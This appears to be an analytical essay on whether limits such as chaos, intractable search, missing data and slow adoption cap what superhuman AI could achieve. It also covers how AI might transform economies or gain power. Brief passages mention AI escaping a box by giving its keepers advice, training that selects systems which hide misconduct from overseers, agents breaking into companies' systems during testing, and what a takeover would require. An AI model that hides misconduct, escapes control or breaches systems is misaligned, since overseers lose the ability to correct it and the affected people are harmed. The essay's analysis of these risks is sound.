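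## Problems that more intelligence does not solve by itself

A better model may solve some of the thousands of problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve, but there are other problems that no model could solve. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls the gap between human ability and the best possible ability "headroom", and compares three games. Almost everyone can play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly, people play chess far worse than machines do, and nobody can plan many bounces ahead in pinball. Headroom can therefore be small because a task is easy enough for people to have mastered it, or because it is too hard for any mind to do well.

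### No better solution exists

In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw. A child who has learned to force a draw will get one against any opponent, however intelligent. Greater intelligence helps only against a child who still makes mistakes, because a cleverer player can set traps.

Physics sets ceilings too. An engine that turns heat into motion can convert at most a fraction 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot) of the heat, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If it takes in heat at 600 °C and releases it at 20 °C, the limit is 66%. An engineer who has reached 60% can improve the engine's output by only another tenth. Communication has a similar limit:

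maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power/noise power)

A channel with a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can reliably carry at most about 10 million bits per second. Doubling the transmitter's power raises that limit by only about one million. Because nothing travels faster than light, a message from Earth takes at least about three minutes to reach Mars.

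Each of these limits applies to one quantity, and people usually want something else. A family that wants a warm house can add insulation when the boiler can't get any better. A fuel cell makes electricity without first turning the fuel's energy into heat, so the limit on heat engines doesn't apply to it. A company can compress a video instead of sending more bits. Greater intelligence can help find such alternatives, but sometimes there are none. A surgeon on Earth who operates a robot on Mars will always wait at least six minutes to see the effect of each cut.

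### The search is too large

Suppose a problem consists of *n* yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by testing complete sets of choices, of which there are 2^*n*. A computer that tests a billion sets per second can handle 54 choices in a year. A computer a thousand times faster can handle 64, and one a million times faster can handle 74. Each thousandfold gain adds about ten choices, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. With 100 choices, the first computer would need 40 trillion years. MIRI gives the example of a 2,048-bit RSA key, which protects encrypted messages. All the computing power in the universe could not find one by trying every possibility.

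Good judgment can shorten a search far more than extra computing power can, as with mathematical proofs, but for some problems it may not help in every case. One example is finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, which computer scientists call an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Most experts believe there is none, though nobody has proved it.

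In the discussion of *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, one commenter applied this to self-improvement. Designing circuits involves a version of the tour problem, and managing a computer's memory involves another problem of the same kind, so a system that tried to improve its own hardware and software might soon run into diminishing returns. But the commenter also acknowledged that NP-hardness describes how the worst cases grow. Average cases may be much easier, and the circuits that engineers want may have regularities that make them easier still. Another commenter replied that hardware and software had already improved quickly even though designers faced the same problems throughout.

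An approximate answer is also often good enough. A van that visits 30 addresses and returns to the first has more than four million trillion trillion possible routes. The delivery company doesn't need the best one, because a route that is 2% longer costs about 2% more in fuel. This weakens the claim that intractable problems stop progress. But it also limits the value of a better planner, because if today's routes are within 2% of the best, no planner, however intelligent, can save more than 2%.

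Approximation does not help when only an exact answer works. For example, an encryption key with one wrong digit will not decrypt the data. Even then, an attacker may find a mathematical shortcut that avoids trying every key, or trick the owner into revealing the right one.

Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that always choosing the action with the best expected result is computationally intractable, so no physical system does it. That includes people, so we can't infer from this limit how far a machine could surpass them at making decisions.

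### Small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the weather as their main example. Simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. If errors doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend forecasts by only about 20 days, because ten doublings would bring the error back to its old size. A millionfold improvement would add 40 days.

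In pinball, errors grow even faster. Heninger (2023) calculates that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk after 12 bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, and quantum physics limits how precise a measurement can be.

Chaos rules out plans that rely on a long chain of exact predictions. In one kind of story about advanced AI, a machine locked in a "box" says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice. The new tone affects the next person the listener meets, and events unfold as the machine calculated until somebody builds the factories it needs. AI Impacts calls this scenario ridiculous, but adds that few people's concerns about AI depend on it.

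AI Impacts also doubts that a machine could manipulate people by simulating their brains. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy possible would stop matching the original within about a second. But it accepts that much human behavior is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because the chaos averages out. Salespeople and swindlers also persuade people without simulating their brains, and chaos wouldn't prevent a machine from using the same methods.

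Averages often remain predictable in other chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast next year's weather in Chicago day by day, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and knowing that is enough for many decisions. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

An agent that can act may not need to predict far ahead. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader points out that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can still control it. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* says that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that take genius to survive. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which can swing chaotically but stays upright if vibrated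 fast enough.

Suppose again that errors double every two days, but a controller measures the system every day and corrects its course. The errors have only one day to grow between corrections, so they stay within about 1.4 times their starting size however long the controller runs. Without corrections, they would be about a billion times larger after 60 days.

This works only while the controller keeps correcting the system. After 20 days without corrections, the error is a thousand times larger. The controller also has to be strong enough to push the system back. People can seed clouds, but nobody can push a hurricane back out to sea, and understanding the hurricane better wouldn't by itself supply the energy to do it.

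### The data do not exist

Sometimes several explanations fit all the available evidence. Suppose patients who chose a certain drug recovered more often than those who didn't. The drug may work, or healthier patients may have been more likely to choose it. If the records contain nothing about the patients' earlier health, nobody can tell which explanation is true by reasoning alone. An experiment that assigns the drug at random can distinguish between them.

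Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues the opposite, that a sufficiently intelligent mind could learn far more from a little data than people do. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flash a message at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have 4.2 million bits, which they eventually interpret as a picture of a universe with five dimensions of space. A new picture arrives every ten years. By the fifth picture, their theory of that universe's physics predicts almost exactly what they see.

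Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its preferred theory. He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, since one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But this limit is very generous. Ten bits could be enough to pick one theory out of about a thousand equally likely ones, and a picture has millions of bits. However, bits that repeat earlier ones or have no connection with the question add nothing.

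titotal, a blogger with a PhD in computational physics, argues that a video of an apple contains little of the relevant information. Once a system has worked out from 20 frames that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st adds almost nothing. Many theories explain that acceleration. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so it looks worse than its simpler rivals.

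Two falling apples attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect, so a video of them dropping side by side would even seem to be evidence against Newton. If two 100-gram apples were half a meter apart and no other force acted on them, each would move about a millionth of a millimeter in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment to measure such an attraction, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage that kept out the wind. The evidence that favored Einstein over Newton came from precise observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun.

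titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites them to work out how a superintelligence could derive general relativity from the two. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A system that confidently derived relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

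This refutes the claim that a few frames would make general relativity probable. Yudkowsky can also be read as making a weaker claim, that the system would include the theory among its hypotheses, and titotal acknowledges that reading. The weaker claim may well be true, since mathematicians had already invented the geometry Einstein needed. But the system would have a very large number of hypotheses, and including the correct one is of little use until new evidence rules out many of the others.

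The thought experiment also gives its humans a lot to start with. They have advanced mathematics, experience of physics in their own universe, a whole civilization of gifted people and ten years per picture, and the senders turn out to be trying to teach them. Later in the story, the humans take over the aliens' world. Although they are the superior thinkers, they still rely on experiments reported in the aliens' physics papers and on an alien they persuade to mix some vials that arrive in the mail.

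A commenter on *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* defends Yudkowsky by pointing to a machine at Cornell that could work out simple physical laws from data. The commenter argues that if such machines beat people at easy cases by orders of magnitude, a superintelligence is more likely to manage the hard ones. That argument is fair only where the data contain the answer.

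More intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally plausible. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments, while experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations would find the right one in ten. At one experiment a month, that is ten months instead of up to 83 years. A real AI system would also start with humanity's published results instead of the three frames of video in the thought experiment. titotal agrees that such a system would be far less constrained, but maintains that it would still need suitable observations and equipment.

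### Other minds respond

People change their behavior when they notice someone exploiting it. They can also make themselves unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random can expect to win a third of the games, draw a third and lose a third, however intelligent the opponent is.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence brings less advantage in real-world strategy the longer the plan, though they expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. An engineer can test the design of a bridge before anyone builds it, but nobody can confidently judge a company's ten-year strategy until it has played out, and the result depends on how many other people react. Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, until the most sophisticated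 model does no better than a rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman also object to comparing AI systems with people who have no AI. They imagine two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Both get excellent engineering, so the second firm's only advantage is in long-term strategy, where they expect intelligence to help least. An AI adviser can explain a recommendation in terms of revenue or market share, but an AI chief executive might have a plan that nobody else could follow, like a chess sacrifice that makes sense only after thousands of variations, and the board would have to trust it blindly. Gans (2025) likewise assumes, in the formal model in *AI as Strategist*, that AI has trouble winning trust where decisions depend on judgment.

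As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. The last column below converts the scores, assuming they follow a bell curve.

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Share of men with lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 88% |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 82% |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 80% |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 76% |
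| Mayors | 0.6 | 73% |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 66% |

Barak and Edelman argue that the ability to process information quickly is not the key to leadership. If it were, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% in that ability, but the heads of large companies earn about three times as much as doctors and score lower.

The scores only weakly support the argument. AI Impacts suggests that chief executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that few people combine these with the highest test scores. A study of the same Swedish data, cited by a commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* on the Alignment Forum, also found higher scores among executives with larger firms and higher pay, though the effect wasn't very large. Like the studies of gifted children, the scores cover only humans.

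Another commenter there objects to the use of chaos theory. A system such as the weather varies within bounds, so its starting point eventually stops mattering, but wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time, and an early advantage can compound. An investor who earns 10% a year instead of 7% has more than twice as much money after 30 years. She needs only slightly better decisions each year, not a 30-year forecast. A chief executive is also limited by reading speed, while an AI system could study every record a company keeps and notice patterns that never reach the summaries executives read.

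Barak and Edelman could reply that the human-led firm can use AI for those decisions too. That works if people can get most of the benefit from systems that have only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman suggest extracting useful short-term parts from systems with long-term goals, but Edelman later agreed that this would probably be extremely hard. A commenter on the forum adds that long-term goals could also arise by accident in training. Trainers who penalize misconduct whenever they discover it may select systems that hide it for longer.

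Since Barak and Edelman wrote their essay, AI has advanced fastest on work that is easy to check, as they expected, but it can also complete much longer tasks than before. AI Impacts concludes, rightly it seems, that their argument suggests AI's advantage in strategy is smaller than one might expect, but does not show that it is close to zero. A reader of Barak's blog makes the related point that an AI system would need only one long-term strategy that works, whereas the essay's title implies that none would work.

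### Limits and headroom

These limits apply to every mind, so no amount of intelligence could do everything. But that doesn't show that people are close to the limits on the problems that matter to them. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines an AI system that does the work of ten trillion unusually capable people, all cooperating at 100 times human speed. It couldn't predict next year's weather day by day, but it could achieve far more than humanity does now. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes the same point. Anyone who claims that little room for improvement remains would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which would also rule out much further human progress.

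A limit can also be real but too high to offer any protection. Yudkowsky points out that a supernova's power is bounded, but a flameproof suit would not withstand it.

A system can outperform people without reaching the limit of what is possible or being good at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that the chess program evaluates as winning. The program still beats every human player. We know that people were far from the limit in chess because machines have surpassed them. Nobody knows how far the best human efforts to cure a disease or win over a parliament are from the best possible ones.

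## From discoveries to transformative effects

A medical discovery helps nobody until it reaches patients. A drug that works in a dish still needs trials, approval and a factory, and faster thinking shortens some of those steps far more than others. The table follows an imaginary drug from the first idea to the first patients, using illustrative figures. "Thinking" in the table means anything that somebody could do at a desk.

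| Step | Months of thinking | Months of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the drug should act on | 8 | 10 |
| Designing and making the molecule | 9 | 12 |
| Testing it in animals | 1 | 10 |
| Testing it in people | 4 | 72 |
| Getting a regulator's approval | 2 | 8 |
| Making and delivering the first batches | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **24** | **120** |

The drug project takes 12 years, two of which are spent thinking. Thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 10.2 years. If thinking took no time at all, the project would still take ten years, only about ten weeks less.

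But a better mind might also choose better drugs to test. Suppose hospitals can run 60 trials at once, each trial lasts six years, and one drug in ten works. Ten trials then end each year, and one new drug reaches patients. If better judgment raised the success rate to one in two, five drugs a year would reach patients, although each would still take ten years. If researchers also found a blood test that showed after two years what a trial now takes six years to show, 30 trials would end each year, and 15 of the drugs would work.

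| | Years from idea to patients | New drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 10 | 1 |
| Half the candidates also work, instead of a tenth | 10 | 5 |
| Trials also take two years instead of six | 6 | 15 |

Instant thought contributes less to this result than knowing in advance which drugs will work or learning more quickly whether they do. Both are harder than thinking fast. In Si's studies, the language models of 2024 were poor at picking good experiments before seeing the results. Researchers would also have to compare the blood test with what happens to patients years later, and a two-year trial can miss harm that appears in the fifth year.

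### Limits other than thinking

Amodei (2024) forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields could compress a century of biomedical progress into a decade. He later used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* for the level of AI whose risks worry him.

Amodei made this forecast even though he thinks factors other than intelligence often limit progress. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page based on his essay, lists five such limits. Experiments take time, some questions need data that nobody has, and some systems are too complex to predict. People may resist a change or have to take part in it, and the laws of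 physics can't be broken. Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he thinks it will find ways around more and more of them over time, except for the laws of physics.

With 15 times as many drugs per year, a century's worth of new drugs could arrive within a decade of the first ones finishing their trials. A century's worth of learning from earlier drugs would be harder to fit in. If each drug takes 12 years, a century allows eight generations, each building on the results of the last. At six years per drug, a decade allows one generation and part of another. Experiments on cells or mice take less time, so laboratory biology could go through many more rounds than medicine.

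A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, thinks Amodei expects too little and doesn't see how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of his bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to treating the list as permanent, but it doesn't show that ways around the bottlenecks exist or that people could find and use them within ten years.

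### How long adoption takes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower transformation. They argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

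By "normal" they don't mean minor. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a speech to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. His disagreement with people who expect sudden change is mostly about how long it takes. He describes four stages:

1. Models gain new abilities.
2. Companies turn those abilities into useful products, such as coding agents.
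3. Early users learn how to work with the products.
4. Organizations, laws and whole industries change to take advantage of them.

Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun even in software. His main evidence is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and kept everything else, which didn't work well. They benefited from electricity when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and also required new labor laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

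The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay, because AI might help plan the reorganization and train the staff, which electricity couldn't do. New companies could also organize around AI from the start. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI may have gradual effects at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies. But even with a perfect reorganization plan, a company may still have to persuade its workers to accept it and a parliament to change the law.

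Narayanan now allows for an important exception. In the speech, he defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had earlier written that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. He still doesn't think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Weak links and explosive growth

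Charles Jones, whose equation underlies most models of the self-improvement loop, expects a delay for a related reason. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes production as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

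He illustrates this with software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. An unlimited supply would make the country only about 2% richer, because people would still need food, houses and nurses. The next table repeats the calculation for larger shares, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the earlier example of thinking and computing.

| Share of the economy in unlimited supply | Largest possible increase in total output |
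|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from weak links |

Fully automating the first half of the economy would at most double output. Going from 90% to 99% automation would raise the maximum increase from tenfold to a hundredfold. Modest effects from early automation therefore don't show that the effects of further automation would also be modest.

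Forecasts therefore depend heavily on when machines take over the last tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones considers AI likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects only modest extra growth in the medium term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

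Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a much faster scenario from the same paper, in which progress everywhere resembles the past progress of computer chips and annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than six years. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, which would double it in less than three years, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

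Other economists think growth could become explosive once machines can do all the work. ShanghaiTech's policy note *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026) contrasts Jones's weak links with a theory of explosive growth through recursive self-improvement, which it attributes to Anton Korinek and others. In the economic part of the argument, if a third of national income goes to the owners of machines, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. But if machines could replace every worker, doubling their number would also double the workforce, so output would double.

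If such machines produce half their own value in goods each year, and their owners spend 60% of that on more machines, the economy grows by 30% a year. Growth speeds up if some of the machines do research that improves the others. A human workforce can't grow this way because people can't be manufactured.

The calculation also helps test more extreme forecasts. *Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the AI 2040 scenario, in which output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. It criticizes these economics as absurd. For output to double every year, machines would have to produce at least their own value annually, even if people consumed nothing, unless the machines quickly became cheaper. This is physically possible, but it would have to be true of mines and power stations as well as data centers.

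Jones's opponents can accept that weak links matter, but they need to show that machines will eventually eliminate them all. That is difficult, because land, energy and raw materials could still be scarce even when labor isn't. Korinek's own work with Suh allows for such bottlenecks, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang note in their study of software developers.

### Software and laboratory work so far

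That study provides some of the best evidence on how faster work translates into finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

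| Measure | After adopting the tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers told the researchers that they could do a day's work in minutes, as MIT Sloan reports. Yet 17 times as much code led to only 30% more releases. People still had to review the changes, combine them and decide when the software was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage. In the simple formula with equal weights, unlimited AI output would then raise the total by only 26%. (Their own model links several stages, and AI now helps with some of the later ones too.)

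They also found that the number of new apps on four marketplaces had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A larger share of the apps attracted hardly any users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

These results fit Jones's theory, but they don't measure the full value of AI in software. A release can contain one small repair or a year of new features, and both count as one. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so something else in their work may have changed at the same time, although the researchers tested for this in several ways. Their figures do weaken Kwa's case about Anthropic, because Kwa assumed that AI code is as concise as human code.

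Work with physical materials adds a different obstacle. In a randomized trial, Hong and co-authors had 153 novices attempt tasks in a biology laboratory, some of the novices with help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were about the same size, those figures are roughly four people and five people, respectively.

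Such a small difference doesn't show that AI made the novices worse, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is still evidence against the idea that access to an AI model's knowledge is enough to make a beginner competent in a laboratory. Newer models may give better instructions, but a beginner still has to carry them out by hand.

### Code and conversation

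Some kinds of thinking can affect the world with almost no further steps. An attack on a computer system consists of code, so a machine that finds a flaw and writes a working attack can launch it over the internet within minutes, without a factory or anyone's permission. This may be partly why AI's effect on security flaws became visible so early.

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first, and a repair, like an attack, is only code. But the repair protects people only after they install it, and a hospital may be unable to switch off its equipment for an update. Better AI could therefore help attackers sooner than defenders, even if it found every flaw for both sides at the same time. Defenders could benefit sooner where one company controls the software and can update every copy itself.

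Persuasion can be nearly as direct. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers because they cost the giver money.

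Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in AI as Normal Technology that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The donation result casts some doubt on this prediction but doesn't refute it, since people who give to a cause may agree with it. A single conversation also can't show whether AI could keep people loyal to a harmful project for years while their friends and newspapers argued against it. Grace suggests that if advertisements became much more persuasive, people might soon get much better at resisting them.

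An AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, and each person may be unaware of the others. Even a small persuasive advantage in each conversation could matter in a close election. The system would still need people willing to talk to it, and its opponents could use AI too.

### Transformation without an explosion

In November 2026, the economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that the debate about an intelligence explosion may matter less than people think. In three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an explosion. Smith expects AI to surpass humans in most fields within fairly few years if it just keeps improving at the present rate.

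Smith also doubts that steady improvement in AI would produce steady economic growth. Companies adopt a technology when it becomes useful enough to be worth the cost. Productivity in their part of the economy then rises fast for a while and levels off. Smith cites research that found this pattern for electrification and for machines with built-in computers, and he calls such episodes "little local Singularities".

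Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size, and AI doubles each one's output within five years of becoming useful there. If the industries reach that point one after another, the economy takes 50 years to double, growing by about 1.4% a year. If they all reach it together, the economy doubles in five years, growing by about 15% a year. AI could improve at the same steady pace in both cases.

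Smith's argument convincingly answers anyone who thinks transformation requires an explosion. It is less informative about timing, because companies can take decades to work out how to use a useful technology. Smith and Narayanan can both be right about electricity, because the electric factory may have taken 40 years to develop, while each place that adopted it gained quickly.

In an earlier Noahpinion essay, from mid-2026, Smith wrote that the world had changed surprisingly little even though machines were now smarter than people. He took seriously the idea that human thinking is already close to the best possible in some respects, but he gave three reasons to expect large gains.

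First, people can build more machines. A data center can run more agents whenever someone adds chips, and adding robots could similarly increase the amount of physical work done. This is the main idea behind arguments for explosive growth, and it doesn't require any single machine to be more intelligent than a human.

Second, AI might copy know-how that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. No employee could explain the whole process, because it depends on many small tricks that different people know. Smith suggests that AI could learn these tricks from cameras, smart gloves and sensors, and then test small improvements. That would remove a bottleneck that can't be removed by more reasoning alone, but a company would first have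 to allow the recording, and failed tests would use up time and materials.

Third, some parts of nature may follow patterns that are too complicated for a person to understand but regular enough for a machine to use. Smith calls these "cloud laws". His example is human language, which AI can produce even though linguists never found simple rules that fully describe it. He wonders whether economies or turbulent air are similar. Nobody knows, and success with language is only weak evidence that they are, because AI had an enormous amount of existing text to learn from.

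### Intelligence against other advantages

An economy can be full of capable machines without the machines holding power. Grace doubts that intelligence gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have built up, as in Vinding's comparison of humans and chimpanzees.

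If so, a machine twice as intelligent as any human wouldn't automatically have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Grace argues that we shouldn't expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to match what a whole society can do.

She adds that cleverer people don't generally rule over others. She cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person, which is useful but not overwhelming. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may have none of these. Its owners will probably collect the income from its work, and people may refuse to trust it with important decisions because they can't check its goals.

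This is a strong argument against the idea that one slightly superhuman system would quickly take over. It is much weaker against a large group of systems like MIRI's server farm of Einsteins, which could be equivalent to a society. Grace herself guesses that AI will be better than humans at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating.

Social limits can weaken too. If companies find that AI makes better decisions, they may give it more authority because their competitors are doing so. AI would then gain power without taking it by force. Grace describes a version of this danger in which AI systems own nothing and nobody trusts them, but they are so persuasive that people may willingly hand them power.

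### How many steps harm needs

Most of the obstacles described so far slow benefits. A useful drug has to work, be safe, win approval and reach the people who need it. Someone who wants to cause harm can skip several of these steps and doesn't need anyone's consent. The delays that Amodei and Narayanan describe therefore do less to prevent attacks than to prevent a sudden rise in prosperity.

Jones concludes from his own theory that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

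Suppose a payment network needs all ten of its parts, each of which works 99% of the time. The network works about 90% of the time. Making one part perfect raises this to 91%, while destroying one part brings it to zero. Defenders can reduce the difference by adding spare parts, so that an attacker has to destroy both a part and its spare at once.

How much this matters for catastrophic risk depends on the catastrophe. A large cyberattack could require little beyond thinking and network access. A biological attack would also require laboratory work, which most novices in Hong's trial couldn't complete. To control humanity permanently, an AI system would have to keep power stations, factories and its own computers running while people resisted, so all the advantages on Grace's list would matter.

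Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that this gives institutions many chances to act. In 2026, however, AI agents broke into real companies' systems while developers were still testing the agents (an episode mentioned in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Slow adoption can't prevent harm that happens before anyone outside the laboratory has adopted the system.

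If steady progress is enough to transform the world, it may also be enough to make AI dangerous, in which case evidence against an intelligence explosion is only partly reassuring. Smith thinks that slowing AI down could give safety research time to catch up if progress stays steady, but if an explosion is possible, he expects a slowdown only to delay it by a few years.

Grace thinks whether AI systems could take over the world depends a lot on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it goes toward taking over. Systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't do it, but systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. She thinks it is reasonable to worry that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, but doesn't see how anyone could come to think this overwhelmingly likely.

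## Arguing from what we do not know

Grace compares AI systems with people and societies that we already know something about. Another common argument for expecting incredible effects from AI starts from what we don't know. Written out in full, it has three steps:

1. People can't foresee what an intelligence greater than their own would do.
2. Therefore they can't rule out any outcome.
3. Therefore they should expect incredible outcomes.

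In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that authors who tried to imagine the future of technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall" across it. He thought that once machines surpass human intelligence, our models of the world "must be discarded", and that developments people had believed were a million years away, if possible at all, would probably happen in the 21st century.

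Vinge's "probably" comes from an analogy, although together these passages look like the three-step argument. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and he expected superhuman machines to bring a similar jump. He also made several definite forecasts. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected competition to defeat any ban on building it. He argued that a mind locked up by keepers who thought a million times more slowly would eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Nobody could make that last forecast if superhuman minds were completely unpredictable.

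### From "not ruled out" to "likely"

Step 2 claims too much, because people can rule out some outcomes. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that Vinge's wall isn't entirely opaque, since no machine will prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that any machine acting on the world will need a source of energy and equipment to collect and move it. The limits on prediction, computation and data rule out others.

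For the remaining outcomes, step 2 shows only epistemic possibility, which means that we can't rule them out, not that they could actually happen. Someone who hasn't done the arithmetic can't rule out that 8,051 is prime, but it could never have been prime, because it is 83 × 97. Similarly, nobody today can rule out that a superintelligence could cure aging within a year, but that may also be impossible.

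Step 3 fails because our ignorance is as consistent with dull outcomes as with incredible ones. A superintelligence might cure aging in ten years, or it might spend that time on an approach that doesn't work. We can't rule out either outcome, but they can't both be probable. Expecting the cure requires evidence that favors it, such as a known mechanism or a record of similar successes.

Williams suggests starting from the observation that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This makes the starting probability low, but how low depends on which past cases we compare AI with. Most predictions of a sudden new age have failed, but several inventions as broadly useful as AI eventually transformed the world.

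### Spreading probability evenly

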